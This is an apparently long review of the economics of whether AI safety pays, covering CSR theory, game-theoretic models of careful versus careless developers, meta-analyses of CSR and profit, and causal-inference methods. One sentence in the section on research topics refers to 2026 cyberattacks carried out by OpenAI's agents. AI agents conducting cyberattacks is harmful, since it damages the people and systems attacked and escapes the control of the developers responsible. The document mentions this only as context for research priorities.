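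Suppose an ordinary chatbot costs $10 a month per user to run and sells for $13, while a safer one costs $12 and sells for $16. The safer product earns $4 per user instead of $3, so more companies start to offer it, and competition pushes its price down. At $15, both products earn $3 and no company has a reason to switch. If the price fell further, some companies would drop the precautions. At $15, companies selling the safer chatbot recover the full cost of safety from their customers but earn no more than the others, so comparing the two groups would show no link between safety and profit.

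The result is an average, so a company can do better by noticing unmet demand before its rivals, or worse by spending more on safety than its customers will pay for. The argument also assumes that companies can easily copy one another. Only a few companies build frontier models, and a reputation for safety takes years to earn, so a gap in profits could last a long time. In *Green Management Matters Only If It Yields More Green* (2009), Siegel also expected more of this investment in mature industries, where customers know more about the products. By that reasoning, the market for AI safety should still be small.

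In *The Revival of Corporate Social Responsibility* (2005), the opening chapter of his book *The Market for Virtue*, the political scientist David Vogel calls CSR "a niche rather than a generic strategy" and says that responsible firms are neither more nor less profitable than others. The business case is strongest for companies that use responsibility to attract customers, staff and investors, and for famous global companies that activists have targeted. Most companies fit neither description, but Anthropic fits the first, and any leading AI developer is famous enough to become a target.

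Vogel also argues that CSR usually makes business sense only while its costs stay modest. A filter that adds 5% to the cost of running a model might be modest enough, but a long delay to a new model might not be. Good conduct in one area also does not imply good conduct in another. Enron ran commendable social and environmental programs while it was defrauding its investors.

In their review, Kitzmueller and Shimshack found consistent evidence that consumer demand, activist pressure and politics encourage CSR, but limited systematic evidence that investors' preferences or the labour market do. The limited evidence on the labour market is a reason for some caution about the claim that safety pays by attracting staff.

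### When AI companies have reason to be careful

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, ask what would make AI companies careful. They discuss outside pressure from customers, lawsuits and regulation. Although they think many people in AI companies also want to avoid doing harm, they mostly set this aside to study the worst case, a company that cares only about profit.

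Customers, lawsuits and regulation can each fail to make companies invest enough in safety. Customers can't punish a danger they don't know about, and a developer that is overconfident about its own model will spend too little on safety even if customers would pay for more. Lawsuits fail when harm is too widely spread to attribute to one company. Regulators may not understand the technology well enough to write good rules, and companies can move abroad to avoid national rules. If progress is fast enough, a company could gain a commanding lead before customers or courts have time to react.

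Drug companies also profit from reaching the market early, but they do not generally race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues think the most plausible explanation is that regulation, liability and market forces make companies in established industries pay for more of the harm they cause. Whether safety pays therefore depends partly on laws and institutions, which can change.

### Five conditions

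Safety is most likely to pay when the buyer would be harmed without it. Askell and colleagues cite a 2018 recall of more than 8,000 Volkswagen vehicles over a possible brake fault. Bad brakes endanger pedestrians as well as passengers, so drivers who insist on good brakes for their own sake protect pedestrians too. The interests of the buyer and the people affected overlap much less for software that assesses accused people before trial, because its biases harm the accused and not the court that uses it.

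Safety also pays only if buyers can observe it. Siegel notes that some consumers distrust companies' reports about themselves, and that activists who offer an alternative may be biased in the other direction. Independent audits only partly solve this problem. Even so, Siegel and Donald Vitaliano found that companies whose goods are hard to judge before use, or even after it, are more likely to invest in CSR than companies whose goods buyers can inspect beforehand. One explanation is that buyers who can't check quality look for other signs that a company is trustworthy. An AI company might then gain more from publishing an impressive test report than from an equally expensive safeguard that nobody outside can see.

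When an AI system harms outsiders, the company that made it is likely to pay only if someone can trace the harm back to the company. Investigators may be able to use logs to link a cyberattack to one developer's AI agents. But they have no comparable way to divide responsibility for a gradual loss of trust in online information, to which many companies contribute a little.

The penalty must also be large relative to the gain from carelessness. Suppose skipping a test would earn a company an extra $300 million but add five percentage points to the chance of an accident that would cost it $4 billion. The expected penalty is $200 million, so the company skips the test. If victims could prove who was responsible only half the time, the expected penalty would fall to $100 million. Limited liability also caps the penalty at what the company owns.

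Finally, safety pays only if the company can be cautious without losing its market lead. The first company to build a new kind of AI can hire scarce researchers and sign up customers who would find it expensive to switch. But Askell and colleagues acknowledge that arriving later also has advantages, such as learning from the leader's research and waiting for clearer regulation. The race may also have no end, so a company that falls behind might catch up, though it would still have a reason to hurry.

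A company may accept a costly delay if it trusts its rivals to be careful too. In the model that Askell and her co-authors use, being careful is the better choice for a company if

p·a + (1 − p)·b > p·c + (1 − p)·d

- p is the probability that its rival will be careful.
- a is the company's payoff if both are careful.
- b is its payoff if it is careful and the rival is careless.
- c is its payoff if it is careless and the rival is careful.
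- d is its payoff if both are careless.

Suppose a company earns $100 million if it and its rival are both careful, nothing if only the rival is careless, $80 million if only the company is careless, and $40 million if both are careless. The company should be careful only if it thinks its rival is more than 67% likely to be careful too. A $20 million penalty for carelessness would reduce the last two amounts to $60 million and $20 million, which would lower that threshold to 33%. But if there were no penalty and the company could earn $150 million by overtaking a careful rival, it would do better to be careless however likely its rival was to be careful.

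The five conditions don't all have to hold in full. Tracing harm to the company and penalizing it matter less when the victims are customers, because they can take their business elsewhere. Whoever is harmed, the company weighs what it would lose by being careless against what it would gain, including the value of any lead over competitors.

Researchers can also use the conditions to test the two opposing views. If safety pays in general, it should pay even where a condition fails, and if competition puts careful companies at a disadvantage, they should struggle even where a condition holds.

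| Condition | Prediction if safety pays in general | Prediction if competition punishes safety | Evidence that would help decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| The buyer bears the harm | Buyers reward companies for protecting outsiders | Buyers prefer a cheaper or more capable model to their own protection | Sales after a company adds safeguards for outsiders, compared with safeguards for users |
| The buyer can observe safety | A good name wins customers without test results | Buyers ignore test results | Sales and prices after independent safety ratings appear |
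| Someone can trace the harm to its maker | Careless companies lose business even when blame is unclear | Careless companies keep their business even when blame is clear | Lost sales and payouts after accidents, by how clear the cause was |
| The penalty is large relative to the gain | Companies take care even when penalties are small | Companies cut corners even when penalties are large | Changes in conduct after fines and lawsuits of different sizes |
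| Caution does not cost the market lead | Customers wait for a delayed model or come back for it | Careful companies lose customers even with no close rival | Market share before and after delays, with and without a close rival |

If the conditional view is right, reliability for business customers should pay most often. Research on catastrophic risk should pay much less often, and restraint should be hardest to justify commercially when a rival is close behind.

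### Paying is not the same as doing enough

Where safety work is profitable, a company that wants profit will do it anyway. Proof that safety pays can explain why companies do some of this work, but it doesn't show that they do enough.

Besley and Ghatak (2007) demonstrate the difference with a mathematical model in *Retailing public goods*. Companies sell the same product with or without a contribution to a public good, something that benefits everyone who cares about it, whoever paid. Some customers care and pay a higher price, which exactly covers the cost of the contribution. As in McWilliams and Siegel's argument, both kinds of company earn the same profit. Yet the companies supply too little of the public good. They stop when

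f′(G) = α

whereas the best amount for everyone is the one at which

n·f′(G) = α

- G is the total amount of the public good.
- f′(G) is the value of one more unit to each caring customer.
- n is the number of caring customers.
- α (alpha) is the cost of one more unit.

Suppose another dollar of protection against a shared danger is worth 10 cents to each of 100 customers who care about it. Together they would gain $10, but none of them will pay a dollar for a benefit of 10 cents, so no company provides it. If each doubling of total protection adds the same benefit, the market supplies only 1% of the ideal amount. With five such customers it would supply 20%, so a market with a few large buyers may do better. The problem is smaller still for reliability, because the buyer who pays for it receives most of the benefit.

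If all the companies that serve caring customers met a higher standard, those customers could be better off without any company losing profit. But Besley and Ghatak show that the standard would not hold under competition, because any company could attract customers by contributing a little less and charging a lower price.

Their model also implies that each dollar's worth of the public good that governments and charities provide through safety work reduces the companies' contribution by a dollar, until the companies contribute nothing. If companies would have spent $30 million on a kind of safety work and a foundation pays for $10 million of it, the companies spend $20 million and the total stays at $30 million. The foundation would achieve more by paying for work that companies have little reason to do.

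Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) tried to identify such work in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*. They sorted 80 safety papers published by Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI between January 2022 and July 2024 by type of research, and considered whether each type would help a company's reputation, prepare it for regulation or make its models more useful. The largest group, 39% of the papers, concerned better ways to train models on human feedback, which can also make a chatbot more helpful. Only one paper involved creating misbehaving models to study them, and none dealt specifically with dangers from interactions between AI systems. The researchers expected both topics to progress slowly without outside support.

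Commercial usefulness explains only part of the pattern. Interpretability accounted for 24% of the papers, although Dario Amodei has said that Anthropic's work on it had no commercial use for years. The count also leaves out unpublished research. It predates the 2026 cyberattacks by OpenAI's agents, which may have given companies a stronger commercial reason to study how AI systems behave in groups.

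In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) examined 1,178 papers on safety and reliability. Only 4% of the papers from AI companies dealt with high-stakes problems in actual use, such as misinformation, persuasion and medical or financial advice. They argue that companies have commercial reasons to avoid research that could make their products look bad. But the figure for leading universities was only 6%, so the profit motive is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Strauss and colleagues also point out that outside researchers lack data on how people use the models.

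Outside research can still be valuable in areas companies would eventually have covered, because it can get the work done sooner. Suppose a safeguard would prevent $100 million of harm a year, and companies would develop it in three years. If outside researchers have it ready in one year and companies adopt it immediately, the researchers prevent $200 million of harm, even if their work makes no difference after the third year. The benefit depends on how long companies would otherwise have waited, which is hard to know in advance.

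Research that makes safety cheaper can have a different effect from providing safety directly. In Besley and Ghatak's model, companies supply more of the public good when its cost, α, falls. If each doubling of the good adds the same benefit, halving the cost doubles the amount supplied. Outside researchers may also be more willing than companies to publish methods that can make safety cheaper for every developer. Delaney and colleagues note that a company may keep safety research secret if it would help competitors improve their models.

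## What decades of studies found on corporate responsibility and profit

Responsible companies are on average slightly more profitable than others, but the difference is so small that researchers still disagree about whether it is real. The newest evidence comes from meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies. *Demystifying the impact of moderators in the corporate sustainability performance and firm performance relationship* (2026) combines 152 results from 82 studies and finds a positive link. *The Lock-In Effect on ESG and Business Performance Relationship* (Mendonça, Roberto and colleagues, 2025) combines 252 results and finds a weak link between ESG and business performance in general, but no significant link with financial performance. (ESG stands for environmental, social and governance, the investors' label for much of what scholars call CSR.) *How Does ESG Performance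 Affect Earnings?* (2025), a bachelor's thesis at Charles University in Prague, covers 44 studies of American and European companies and finds no reliable link between ESG and return on assets after correcting for unpublished results.

### How a meta-analysis works

A meta-analysis first converts every study's result to a common scale, called an effect size. Here the effect size is usually a correlation, r, which runs from −1 to 1. If r were 0, a company's responsibility would not help predict its profit, while if r were 1, it would predict profit exactly, with more responsible companies earning more.

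A correlation of 0.1 means that responsibility scores account for 1% (0.1 squared) of the variation in profit between companies. If both measures follow a bell curve, about 53% of companies with above-average responsibility scores also have above-average profit, compared with 50% if there were no link.

A correlation of 0.1 could still correspond to a large difference in profit. If returns on assets have a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 8 percentage points, a company one standard deviation above average in responsibility would have an expected return 0.8 points above average. On assets of $10 billion, that is $80 million a year. The correlation doesn't show whether an ordinary company could earn that money by becoming more responsible.

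The next step is to average the results, usually giving larger studies more weight. A correlation measured on 100 companies is typically off by about 0.1, which is as large as the link itself. With 10,000 companies, the typical error is about 0.01.

The average correlation between corporate responsibility and profit can hide large differences between settings. In *Strategic CSR*, Vishwanathan, van Oosterhout and colleagues (2020) pooled 344 studies and found an average correlation of 0.07, but they estimated that most of the underlying correlations lie between −0.14 and 0.27. If these follow a bell curve, about a quarter are negative. Adib pooled 52 studies of Indonesian companies and found an average correlation of 0.036, too small to distinguish from zero. Adib attributed 92% of the variation in the results to real differences between the studies rather than chance.

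Publication bias is harder to deal with. Suppose responsibility and profit are unrelated, and 1,000 research teams each study 100 companies. By luck, about 25 teams will find a statistically significant positive correlation of about 0.2 or higher. If journals publish only those 25 papers, a meta-analysis will find a solid link even though there is none.

Small studies need large effects to reach statistical significance, so a common test checks whether less precise studies report larger effects:

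E = β₀ + β₁·SE + error

- E is the effect that a study reports.
- SE is its standard error, the typical size of its chance error.
- β₁ measures how much reported effects grow as studies become less precise. Without publication bias it should be close to zero.
- β₀ is the effect that a perfectly precise study would be expected to find.

If β₀ is 0.02 and β₁ is 1, a study of 100 companies will report 0.12 on average and a study of 10,000 will report 0.03, while the corrected estimate is 0.02. *Do Female Directors Raise ESG Ratings?* (2026) applies this test to research on company boards. Less precise studies reported larger effects, but a small positive effect remained after correction.

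### The main estimates

The best-known estimate comes from Orlitzky, Schmidt and Rynes (2003), *Corporate social and financial performance*, which found an average correlation of 0.18 across 52 studies. Margolis, Elfenbein and Walsh (2009), in *Does it Pay to Be Good...And Does it Matter?*, found 0.13. Friede, Busch and Bassen (2015) covered the most studies, about 2,200, by combining 60 earlier reviews. Some of those reviews tallied studies by the direction of their results, and others pooled correlations. Wang, Dou and Jia (2016) covered 42 studies. Hirsch, Petersen and colleagues (2023), in *CSR and firm profitability*, gathered 7,800 results from 512 studies.

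| Year | Meta-analysis | Studies or results pooled | Measure | Pooled result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 | Orlitzky and colleagues | 52 studies | Correlation | 0.18, or 0.36 after correction for measurement error |
| 2009 | Margolis and colleagues | 251 studies | Correlation | 0.13 |
| 2015 | Friede, Busch and Bassen | 723 studies | Vote count | 48% positive, 7% negative, the rest neutral or mixed |
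| 2015 | Friede, Busch and Bassen | 25 earlier meta-analyses | Correlation | 0.11, or 0.15 after correction |
| 2016 | Wang, Dou and Jia | 42 studies, 119 results | Effect size | Positive and significant |
| 2020 | Vishwanathan and colleagues | 344 studies | Correlation | 0.07, or 0.03 with other company characteristics held constant |
| 2023 | Hirsch and colleagues | 512 studies, 7,800 results | Regression results | Small and positive, with publication bias |
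| 2025 | Mendonça and colleagues | 252 results | Effect size | Not significant for financial performance |
| 2025 | *How Does ESG Performance Affect Earnings?* | 44 studies | Regression results and partial correlations | Indistinguishable from zero after correction for publication bias |
| 2026 | *Demystifying the impact of moderators* | 82 studies, 152 results | Effect size | Positive and significant |

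The figure of 0.36, which TIAS's *Corporate social and financial performance* (2008) quotes in its summary of Orlitzky's work, is an estimate of what perfect measurements would show. Random errors in measuring responsibility or profit weaken the correlation between them, and a standard formula reverses this:

corrected r = observed r / √(reliability of the responsibility measure × reliability of the profit measure)

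Reliability is the share of a measure's variance that is not random error. If it is 0.5 for both measures, correcting for measurement error raises the correlation from 0.18 to 0.36. The correction is reasonable in principle, but an assumption about reliability can double the result, so the observed correlations are a safer basis for comparing the meta-analyses.

For part of their work, Friede and his co-authors used vote counting, which sorts studies into positive, negative and unclear, and counts each group. They reported that roughly 90% of studies found a "nonnegative" relation, and IR Impact's *Largest-ever analysis of ESG investment studies sees 'well-founded' relation to profit* repeated their conclusion that the business case is very well founded. But in the vote count, nearly half of the nonnegative studies were neutral or mixed. Positive findings still greatly outnumbered negative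 ones among published studies, 48% to 7%.

A vote count can't show how large the link is, and it can miss a real link when the studies are small. If the true correlation is 0.1, only about 17% of studies with 100 companies will find a statistically significant link, and the other 83% will mostly count as neutral. With 1,000 companies per study, 89% will find one. The same link can therefore look rare or nearly universal, depending on the size of the studies. A vote count also can't include unpublished studies.

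Friede and his co-authors also found that only 16% of 155 studies of investment portfolios were positive, compared with 57% of other studies. They attribute the gap to fund fees and market noise. Another possibility is that share prices already reflect the value of responsible conduct, so later buyers gain nothing from it. The paper acknowledges support from Deutsche Asset & Wealth Management, a fund manager.

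The meta-analyses also disagree about publication bias. Vishwanathan and colleagues ran several tests and found none, whereas Hirsch and colleagues found a bias towards statistically significant results. This may be partly because the two teams used different kinds of data. Hirsch's team examined regression results, which are usually a paper's main findings, while many of the correlations in Vishwanathan's sample come from background tables that authors publish regardless of the results. Even so, the thesis from Prague suggests that correcting for publication bias may entirely remove the link between corporate responsibility and return on assets in rich countries.

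### Why the estimates differ

Surveys produce the largest correlations. Vishwanathan and colleagues found an average of 0.13 when companies described their own responsibility, 0.08 when researchers used records such as emissions or donations, and 0.05 when they used outside ratings. A manager who thinks well of the company may exaggerate both its conduct and its results. Surveys supplied 35% of the data in Orlitzky's meta-analysis but only 9% in Vishwanathan's, which helps explain why the later estimate is lower.

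The link may also have weakened. Excluding surveys, Vishwanathan's team found an average correlation of 0.14 in studies published before 1998 and 0.03 in later ones. They suggest that responsible practices became so common that they no longer distinguished one company from another, which is what Dario Amodei expects to happen with safety practices in a race to the top. Friede and his co-authors, however, found no decline since the mid-1990s, though two of their four tests showed higher correlations in earlier years.

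Corporate responsibility has slightly different links with accounting profit and market value, and studies disagree on which is stronger. Orlitzky and colleagues found a stronger link with accounting measures. In Vishwanathan's data, the link is 0.07 for accounting measures and 0.06 for market measures, but the market link is stronger once other company characteristics are held constant. *Economic development matters*, a meta-analysis of 142 studies of environmental performance, also finds a stronger link with market measures. It finds a weaker link for service companies, which resemble AI developers more than manufacturers do.

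The correlation with profit differs only slightly between kinds of responsibility. If safety pays mainly when the buyer would otherwise suffer the harm, treating customers well should be more profitable than treating outsiders well. In Vishwanathan's data, the correlation with profit is 0.06 for conduct toward customers, 0.05 for the natural environment and 0.08 for local communities. With other characteristics held constant, the figures are 0.04 for customers, 0.03 for communities and 0.02 for the environment. That order fits the prediction, but the differences are too small to be strong evidence for it, and the categories are broad enough to mix profitable and unprofitable projects.

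Results by country are also mixed. Wang, Dou and Jia found a stronger link in advanced economies, while Friede and colleagues found the highest share of positive studies in emerging markets. Hirsch and colleagues found stronger effects in China than in the United States.

The reported link between corporate responsibility and profit also varies by type of journal. *Institutional Logics in the Study of Organizations* (2015) examines the 33,878 observations in Orlitzky's sample and finds that average correlations in economics, finance and accounting journals were about half as large as those in journals on social issues in management. Stricter methods or editors' expectations could produce this pattern.

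Researchers can reach opposite conclusions from the same data. Berchicci and King (2020), in *Evidence on social and financial performance*, examined six influential articles from a single journal, all based on company ratings by the research firm Kinder, Lydenberg and Domini. The earliest, from 1997, found that responsible companies were more profitable. In 2000 McWilliams and Siegel accounted for research and development (R&D) spending, which can raise profits and may go along with responsibility, and the link disappeared. A 2008 article found a benefit only for companies that spend little on R&D. That result would be discouraging for AI developers. A 2012 article found that responsibility paid for companies with very low or very high scores but not for those in between.

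The choices made in these articles can be combined into 3,200 different statistical models. Berchicci and King found that the results depend especially on what researchers compare. Companies with higher responsibility scores tend to do better financially than other companies, but the same company tends to do worse in the years when its own score is higher.

### When ratings of the same company disagree

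Many studies measure responsibility with scores from rating agencies, which often disagree. Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon (2022) compared the scores of six agencies and found that correlations between pairs ranged from 0.38 to 0.71, with an average of 0.54. More than half of the disagreement arose because agencies measured the same thing in different ways. One might judge a company's treatment of workers by staff turnover and another by the number of lawsuits. Most of the rest arose because the agencies covered different topics.

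Rating agencies that cover different topics are measuring different things, so a company can be responsible by one definition and irresponsible by another, and no formula can recover a single true score. If the disagreement were only random error, it would make the measured link with profit weaker than the true one. Two equally reliable ratings that correlate at 0.54 each have a reliability of 0.54, so a true correlation of 0.10 with profit would appear as 0.10 × √0.54, or about 0.07.

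*Why Do ESG Disagree?* (2026), a survey of this research, concludes that ESG seems to affect financial results mainly by indirect routes, such as the extra return investors demand for risk. Indirect effects are harder to detect when the measure of ESG is so uncertain.

### Where the link might come from

Vishwanathan and colleagues tested four ways in which responsible conduct might lead to profit. For each, they estimated how strongly responsibility is associated with an intermediate step, and how strongly that step is associated with financial performance. Multiplying the two estimates gives the strength of the link between responsibility and financial performance through that step.

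| Route | Responsibility to intermediate step | Intermediate step to financial performance | Size of route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better reputation | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| More support from staff, customers and others | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.002 |
| Lower risk | −0.04 | −0.09 | 0.004 |
| More innovation | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.004 |

Together, the four routes account for about 0.015 of the link, or about a fifth. The remaining 0.06 is unexplained. Reputation, on which much of the commercial case for AI safety rests, has the largest effect of the four, but it is still tiny. That effect was also no longer statistically significant when the analysis was limited to studies that followed companies over time, possibly because there were fewer of them.

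The intermediate steps are hard to measure, which may be one reason they explain so little. Some studies in the sample measured reputation by advertising spending and innovation by R&D spending. By that measure, an AI company that spends heavily on R&D would count as innovative even if its safety work had produced no new ideas.

None of the meta-analyses in the table found that responsible companies generally do worse financially. This is evidence against the claim that responsibility generally puts companies at a competitive disadvantage. However, the data may omit companies that failed early, and the studies rarely cover anything like holding back a company's most valuable product. The pooled correlation also does not show why responsible companies do slightly better. Their conduct may raise profits, but profitable companies also have more money to spend on good conduct, and capable managers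 may produce both.

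## Does responsible conduct cause profit?

To say that responsibility pays, researchers need to know how a company's profit would change if it behaved better and nothing else about it changed. Comparing responsible companies with others answers this only if the two groups are alike in everything else that affects profit. Usually they differ, and economists call the resulting problem endogeneity. In a simple model,

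profit = a + b·R + u

- R is the company's responsibility score.
- b is the change in profit that one more point of responsibility causes.
- u is everything else that makes one company more profitable than another, such as luck, management and market position.
- a is a constant.

A researcher who only compares scores with profits does not measure b. The comparison gives

b + Cov(R, u) / Var(R)

where Var(R) is how widely the scores vary and Cov(R, u) is how far they rise and fall together with the other causes of profit. If well-managed companies also score higher, the second part is positive and the researcher overstates the benefit of responsibility. A larger sample doesn't help, because the error is about as big with 100,000 companies as with 100.

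### Three sources of endogeneity

Profit may cause responsible conduct, since a company with money to spare after a good year can afford cleaner equipment and more generous benefits. In *The Corporate Social Performance–Financial Performance Link* (1997), Sandra Waddock and Samuel Graves examined ratings of 469 large American companies. Profitable companies had better scores the following year, and companies with better scores went on to earn higher profits. Waddock and Graves called this a virtuous circle. If they are right, a simple correlation between responsibility and profit combines both effects and overstates how much responsibility contributes to profit. The same confusion could easily arise in AI, where a company that raises $10 billion can double its safety team the next month. The larger team would then be associated with the funding without having caused it.

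Another danger is leaving out something that raises both responsibility and profit. R&D spending is the standard example, because the link between responsibility and profit disappeared once McWilliams and Siegel controlled for R&D. Suppose each extra percentage point of sales spent on R&D adds half a point to a company's return on assets, and companies with high responsibility scores spend two points more on R&D. Their return on assets will be one point higher even if responsibility has no effect.

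One remedy is to compare each company with itself in other years, which removes the effect of any trait that never changes. Andrew King and Michael Lenox did this for 652 American manufacturers between 1987 and 1996. According to *Does it Really Pay to Be Green?*, by the asset manager Mirova, they found that lower pollution went with higher market value, but only under the right conditions. The method can't separate the effect of lower pollution from that of other changes made at the same time. A new chief executive might cut both pollution and wasteful spending in the same year, and the researcher would attribute the whole gain in market value to the lower pollution.

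Selection is a problem because companies adopt the practices that suit them. Suppose a safety programme would earn half of all companies $10 million each and cost the other half $10 million each. If only the first half adopt it, a researcher who tracks their profits will find an average gain of $10 million, although the average would be zero if every company adopted it. Roberto Garcia-Castro, Miguel Ariño and Miguel Canela addressed this in *Does Social Performance Really Lead to Financial Performance?* (2010) by treating responsibility as a strategic choice that managers make when they expect it to be profitable for their company. Once they allowed for this in data on American companies, the positive link between responsibility and financial performance no longer held.

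Their main tool was an instrument, something that affects a company's profit only by changing how responsibly the company behaves. Good instruments are rare. *A New Approach for Addressing Endogeneity Issues* (2020) tries to correct all three problems, using 18,110 yearly records of 2,853 Chinese companies from 2008 to 2015. It measures responsibility by charitable gifts, and its instruments are the share of women on a company's board and the years of three major earthquakes. After the corrections, companies that gave more earned a higher return on assets.

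Neither instrument is convincing. Women on a board take part in decisions that have nothing to do with charity, and those decisions may affect profit. The case for using earthquakes is that companies donate more after a disaster, but in the estimates they donated less in earthquake years. The model also adjusts for each year separately, which might explain this result but makes it hard to know what the instrument measures.

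Many researchers use a company's own past as the instrument. They predict this year's change in responsibility from its level two or more years ago, a technique that belongs to the generalized method of moments. *Corporate social responsibility performance, reporting and generalized methods of moments (GMM)* (Velte, 2022) reviewed 131 studies that use it to examine the causes or consequences of CSR, and concluded that responsible conduct raises both accounting profit and market value. The review also cites an estimate that almost 90% of papers in leading journals had not dealt with endogeneity adequately. However, the technique assumes that what a company did years ago affects today's profit only through what the company is doing now, which is false if good conduct takes years to pay off.

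### Which comes first

There is evidence of such a delay. Hang, Geyer-Klingeberg and Rathgeber (2019), in *It is merely a matter of time*, pooled 893 results from 142 studies of environmental performance and sorted them by which came first, the environmental record or the profit, and by how many years. They used partial correlations, which measure the link that remains after a study has accounted for its other variables:

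r = t / √(t² + df)

Here t is the study's estimate divided by its standard error, and df is roughly the number of observations minus the number of quantities the study estimates. A result with t = 2 and df = 396, for example, gives a partial correlation of 0.10.

| Gap in years | Environmental record first, profit later | Profit first, environmental record later |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.030 | 0.104 |
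| 2 | 0.110 | −0.058 (not significant) |
| 3 | 0.158 | 0.055 (not significant) |
| 5 | 0.117 | no estimate |

Hang and his co-authors conclude that profit and environmental investment each increase the other, but at different speeds. Companies spend spare money on quick environmental projects within a year. Deeper changes, such as a redesigned production process, take at least two years to raise profit.

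The order of events is still weak evidence of causation. Good management could produce clean factories in one year and high profits three years later. The rows of the table also draw on different studies, so the jump from 0.030 to 0.110 may partly reflect different companies or methods. If the delay is real, AI developers might have to fund their safety work through several generations of models before they saw a return.

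### Proposals that narrowly pass

A lottery that made some companies more responsible and left others alone would avoid all these problems. The closest substitute comes from shareholder votes. Shareholders of American companies can propose measures such as a sustainability report or a policy against discrimination, and the others vote on them at the annual meeting. A company where 80% of the votes favour such a proposal probably differs in many ways from one where 10% do. But a result of 50.1% instead of 49.9% may depend on whether one fund manager remembered to vote. Companies just above and just below the line should therefore be alike on average, apart from the result:

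effect = (average outcome just above 50%) − (average outcome just below 50%)

This method is called regression discontinuity. Researchers fit a curve to the results on each side of the line and measure the jump between the two curves at that line.

Close votes also make it easier to measure a proposal's effect on the share price. If everyone expects a proposal to pass, the price reflects its value before the meeting and hardly moves afterwards. But suppose passing would add 1% to a company's value and investors think the chances are even. The price already includes half a percent, so it rises by half a percent if the proposal passes and falls by half a percent if it fails. The difference between companies where the proposal passes and companies where it fails is therefore the full 1%.

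*Does Corporate Social Responsibility Lead to Superior Financial Performance?* (Flammer, 2015) applied this method to 2,729 proposals from 1997 to 2012. On the day of the vote, shares in companies where a proposal narrowly passed did 0.92% better than shares in companies where one narrowly failed. Managers can usually ignore such votes, so Flammer adjusted for the proposals they did ignore and estimated that adopting one raises a company's value by about 1.77%. Accounting profit, sales growth and output per worker also improved in the following years.

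Flammer's study of shareholder proposals is the best evidence that responsible conduct can cause profit, but it covers a narrow range of cases. Most proposals fail by a wide margin, so the estimate depends on a small number of close votes, at companies where about half the voting shareholders already thought the measure worthwhile. The measures were mostly cheap, and the gains were smaller at companies that were already responsible. The results don't show what happens when a company holds back its most valuable product.

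Close votes may also be less random than they look. In *How Close Are Close Shareholder Votes?* (2019), Laurent Bach and Daniel Metzger found that managers win more of the closest votes on shareholder proposals than chance would predict. Managers who see a defeat coming may lobby large investors, and companies whose managers lobby well may differ from other companies in ways that affect profit.

Researchers have few chances to repeat the test at AI companies. Founders hold most of the votes at Meta and Alphabet, so no proposal can narrowly pass there against their wishes.

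### How investors react to news

Share prices can also show what investors think of a company's conduct on the day they learn of it. An event study compares a share's actual return with the return that the market's movement would predict:

abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return)

Researchers estimate α (alpha) and β (beta) from the share's earlier behaviour. If β is 1.5 and α is zero, a 1% rise in the market predicts a 1.5% rise in the share. If the share rises by 3% that day, the abnormal return is 1.5%.

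Philipp Krüger used this method in *Corporate Goodness and Shareholder Wealth* (2015) to study 2,116 pieces of good and bad news about the social and environmental conduct of 745 American companies between 2001 and 2007. Share prices fell clearly after bad news and slightly after good news. But investors welcomed good news from companies with a history of poor relations with workers, communities or others affected by the business. They reacted worst to good news when managers seemed likely to be spending shareholders' money to improve their own reputations.

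That may explain why Krüger's results differ so much from Flammer's. Shareholders put forward the proposals in Flammer's study, often against managers' wishes, whereas managers choose most of the good works reported in the news. The gap between how share prices react to good and bad news also fits the view that preventing harm pays better than doing visible good. But bad news often brings lawsuits and fines, so the fall in price reflects those costs as well as any loss of reputation.

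An event study measures investors' opinion rather than profit, and it needs a record of normal trading. Anthropic's shares had traded for less than two weeks when the company announced the delay to its next model, which is too short a period to estimate how they usually move with the market.

### Influential findings and their challengers

George Serafeim of Harvard Business School co-wrote two of the few papers on this subject that many executives and investors know. *Corporate Sustainability: First Evidence on Materiality* (2016), written with Mozaffar Khan and Aaron Yoon, separates social and environmental issues that are likely to affect an industry's finances, called material, from those that aren't. For example, data security is material for a software company, while water use may not be. Companies with good ratings on material issues had higher share returns than companies with poor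 ones, but good ratings on immaterial issues were not associated with higher returns.

The paper offers some of the most direct support for the idea that responsibility pays only under certain conditions, but a 2022 reanalysis by Berchicci and King found its materiality result fragile. The two had already shown how much results in this field depend on the choice of statistical model. When they varied the choices behind this result, many equally reasonable ones produced no reliable link between material issues and share returns, and they concluded that the original finding may have been a statistical artefact. The idea of materiality may still be right, but this evidence for it is weak.

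Serafeim wrote the more famous paper, *The Impact of Corporate Sustainability on Organizational Processes and Performance* (2014), with Robert Eccles and Ioannis Ioannou. It compares 90 American companies that adopted many environmental and social policies early with 90 that adopted few. From 1993 to 2010, the first group earned an abnormal return of 0.96% a month and the second 0.59%, weighted by market value. The gap was about 4.5% a year, or about 2% with every company weighted equally. Eccles and colleagues concluded that the sustainable companies significantly outperformed the others in share returns and accounting profit. Al Gore, the former American vice president, was among those who cited the paper in support of sustainable investing.

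For the comparison, the researchers estimated the probability that each company would be in the sustainable group, based on its size, profitability, sales, debt and market value. They then paired each sustainable company with one from the same industry that had nearly the same probability but few sustainability policies. According to the paper, the two probabilities differed by less than 0.01 in 88 of the 90 pairs.

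King (2024), in *Do Sustainable Companies Have Better Financial Performance?*, could not reproduce this. He matched an average of nine companies by the same standard. He then simulated the matching 500 times under favourable conditions and typically found 12 to 20 matches, never 88. He could not tell exactly which 90 companies the original paper had used, only that they were probably among 109 candidates. So he drew 400 random groups of 90 and matched each group by four standards, from strict to loose, giving 1,600 versions of the comparison.

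About three quarters of the versions showed higher share returns for the sustainable companies, but the difference was not statistically significant in any of them. The results for accounting profit tended to favour the other companies. Out of 3,080 comparisons, 10 significantly favoured the sustainable companies and 109 significantly favoured the others. As a check, King randomly relabelled the companies in each pair to remove any real link between sustainability and performance, and got broadly similar results.

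The 1,600 versions reuse the same companies, so they are not independent tests. The strictest ones contain so few pairs that they would miss even a large difference. King also notes a hint of a positive signal in the share returns. His replication therefore removes a reason to believe that sustainable companies do better, but it doesn't rule out that they do.

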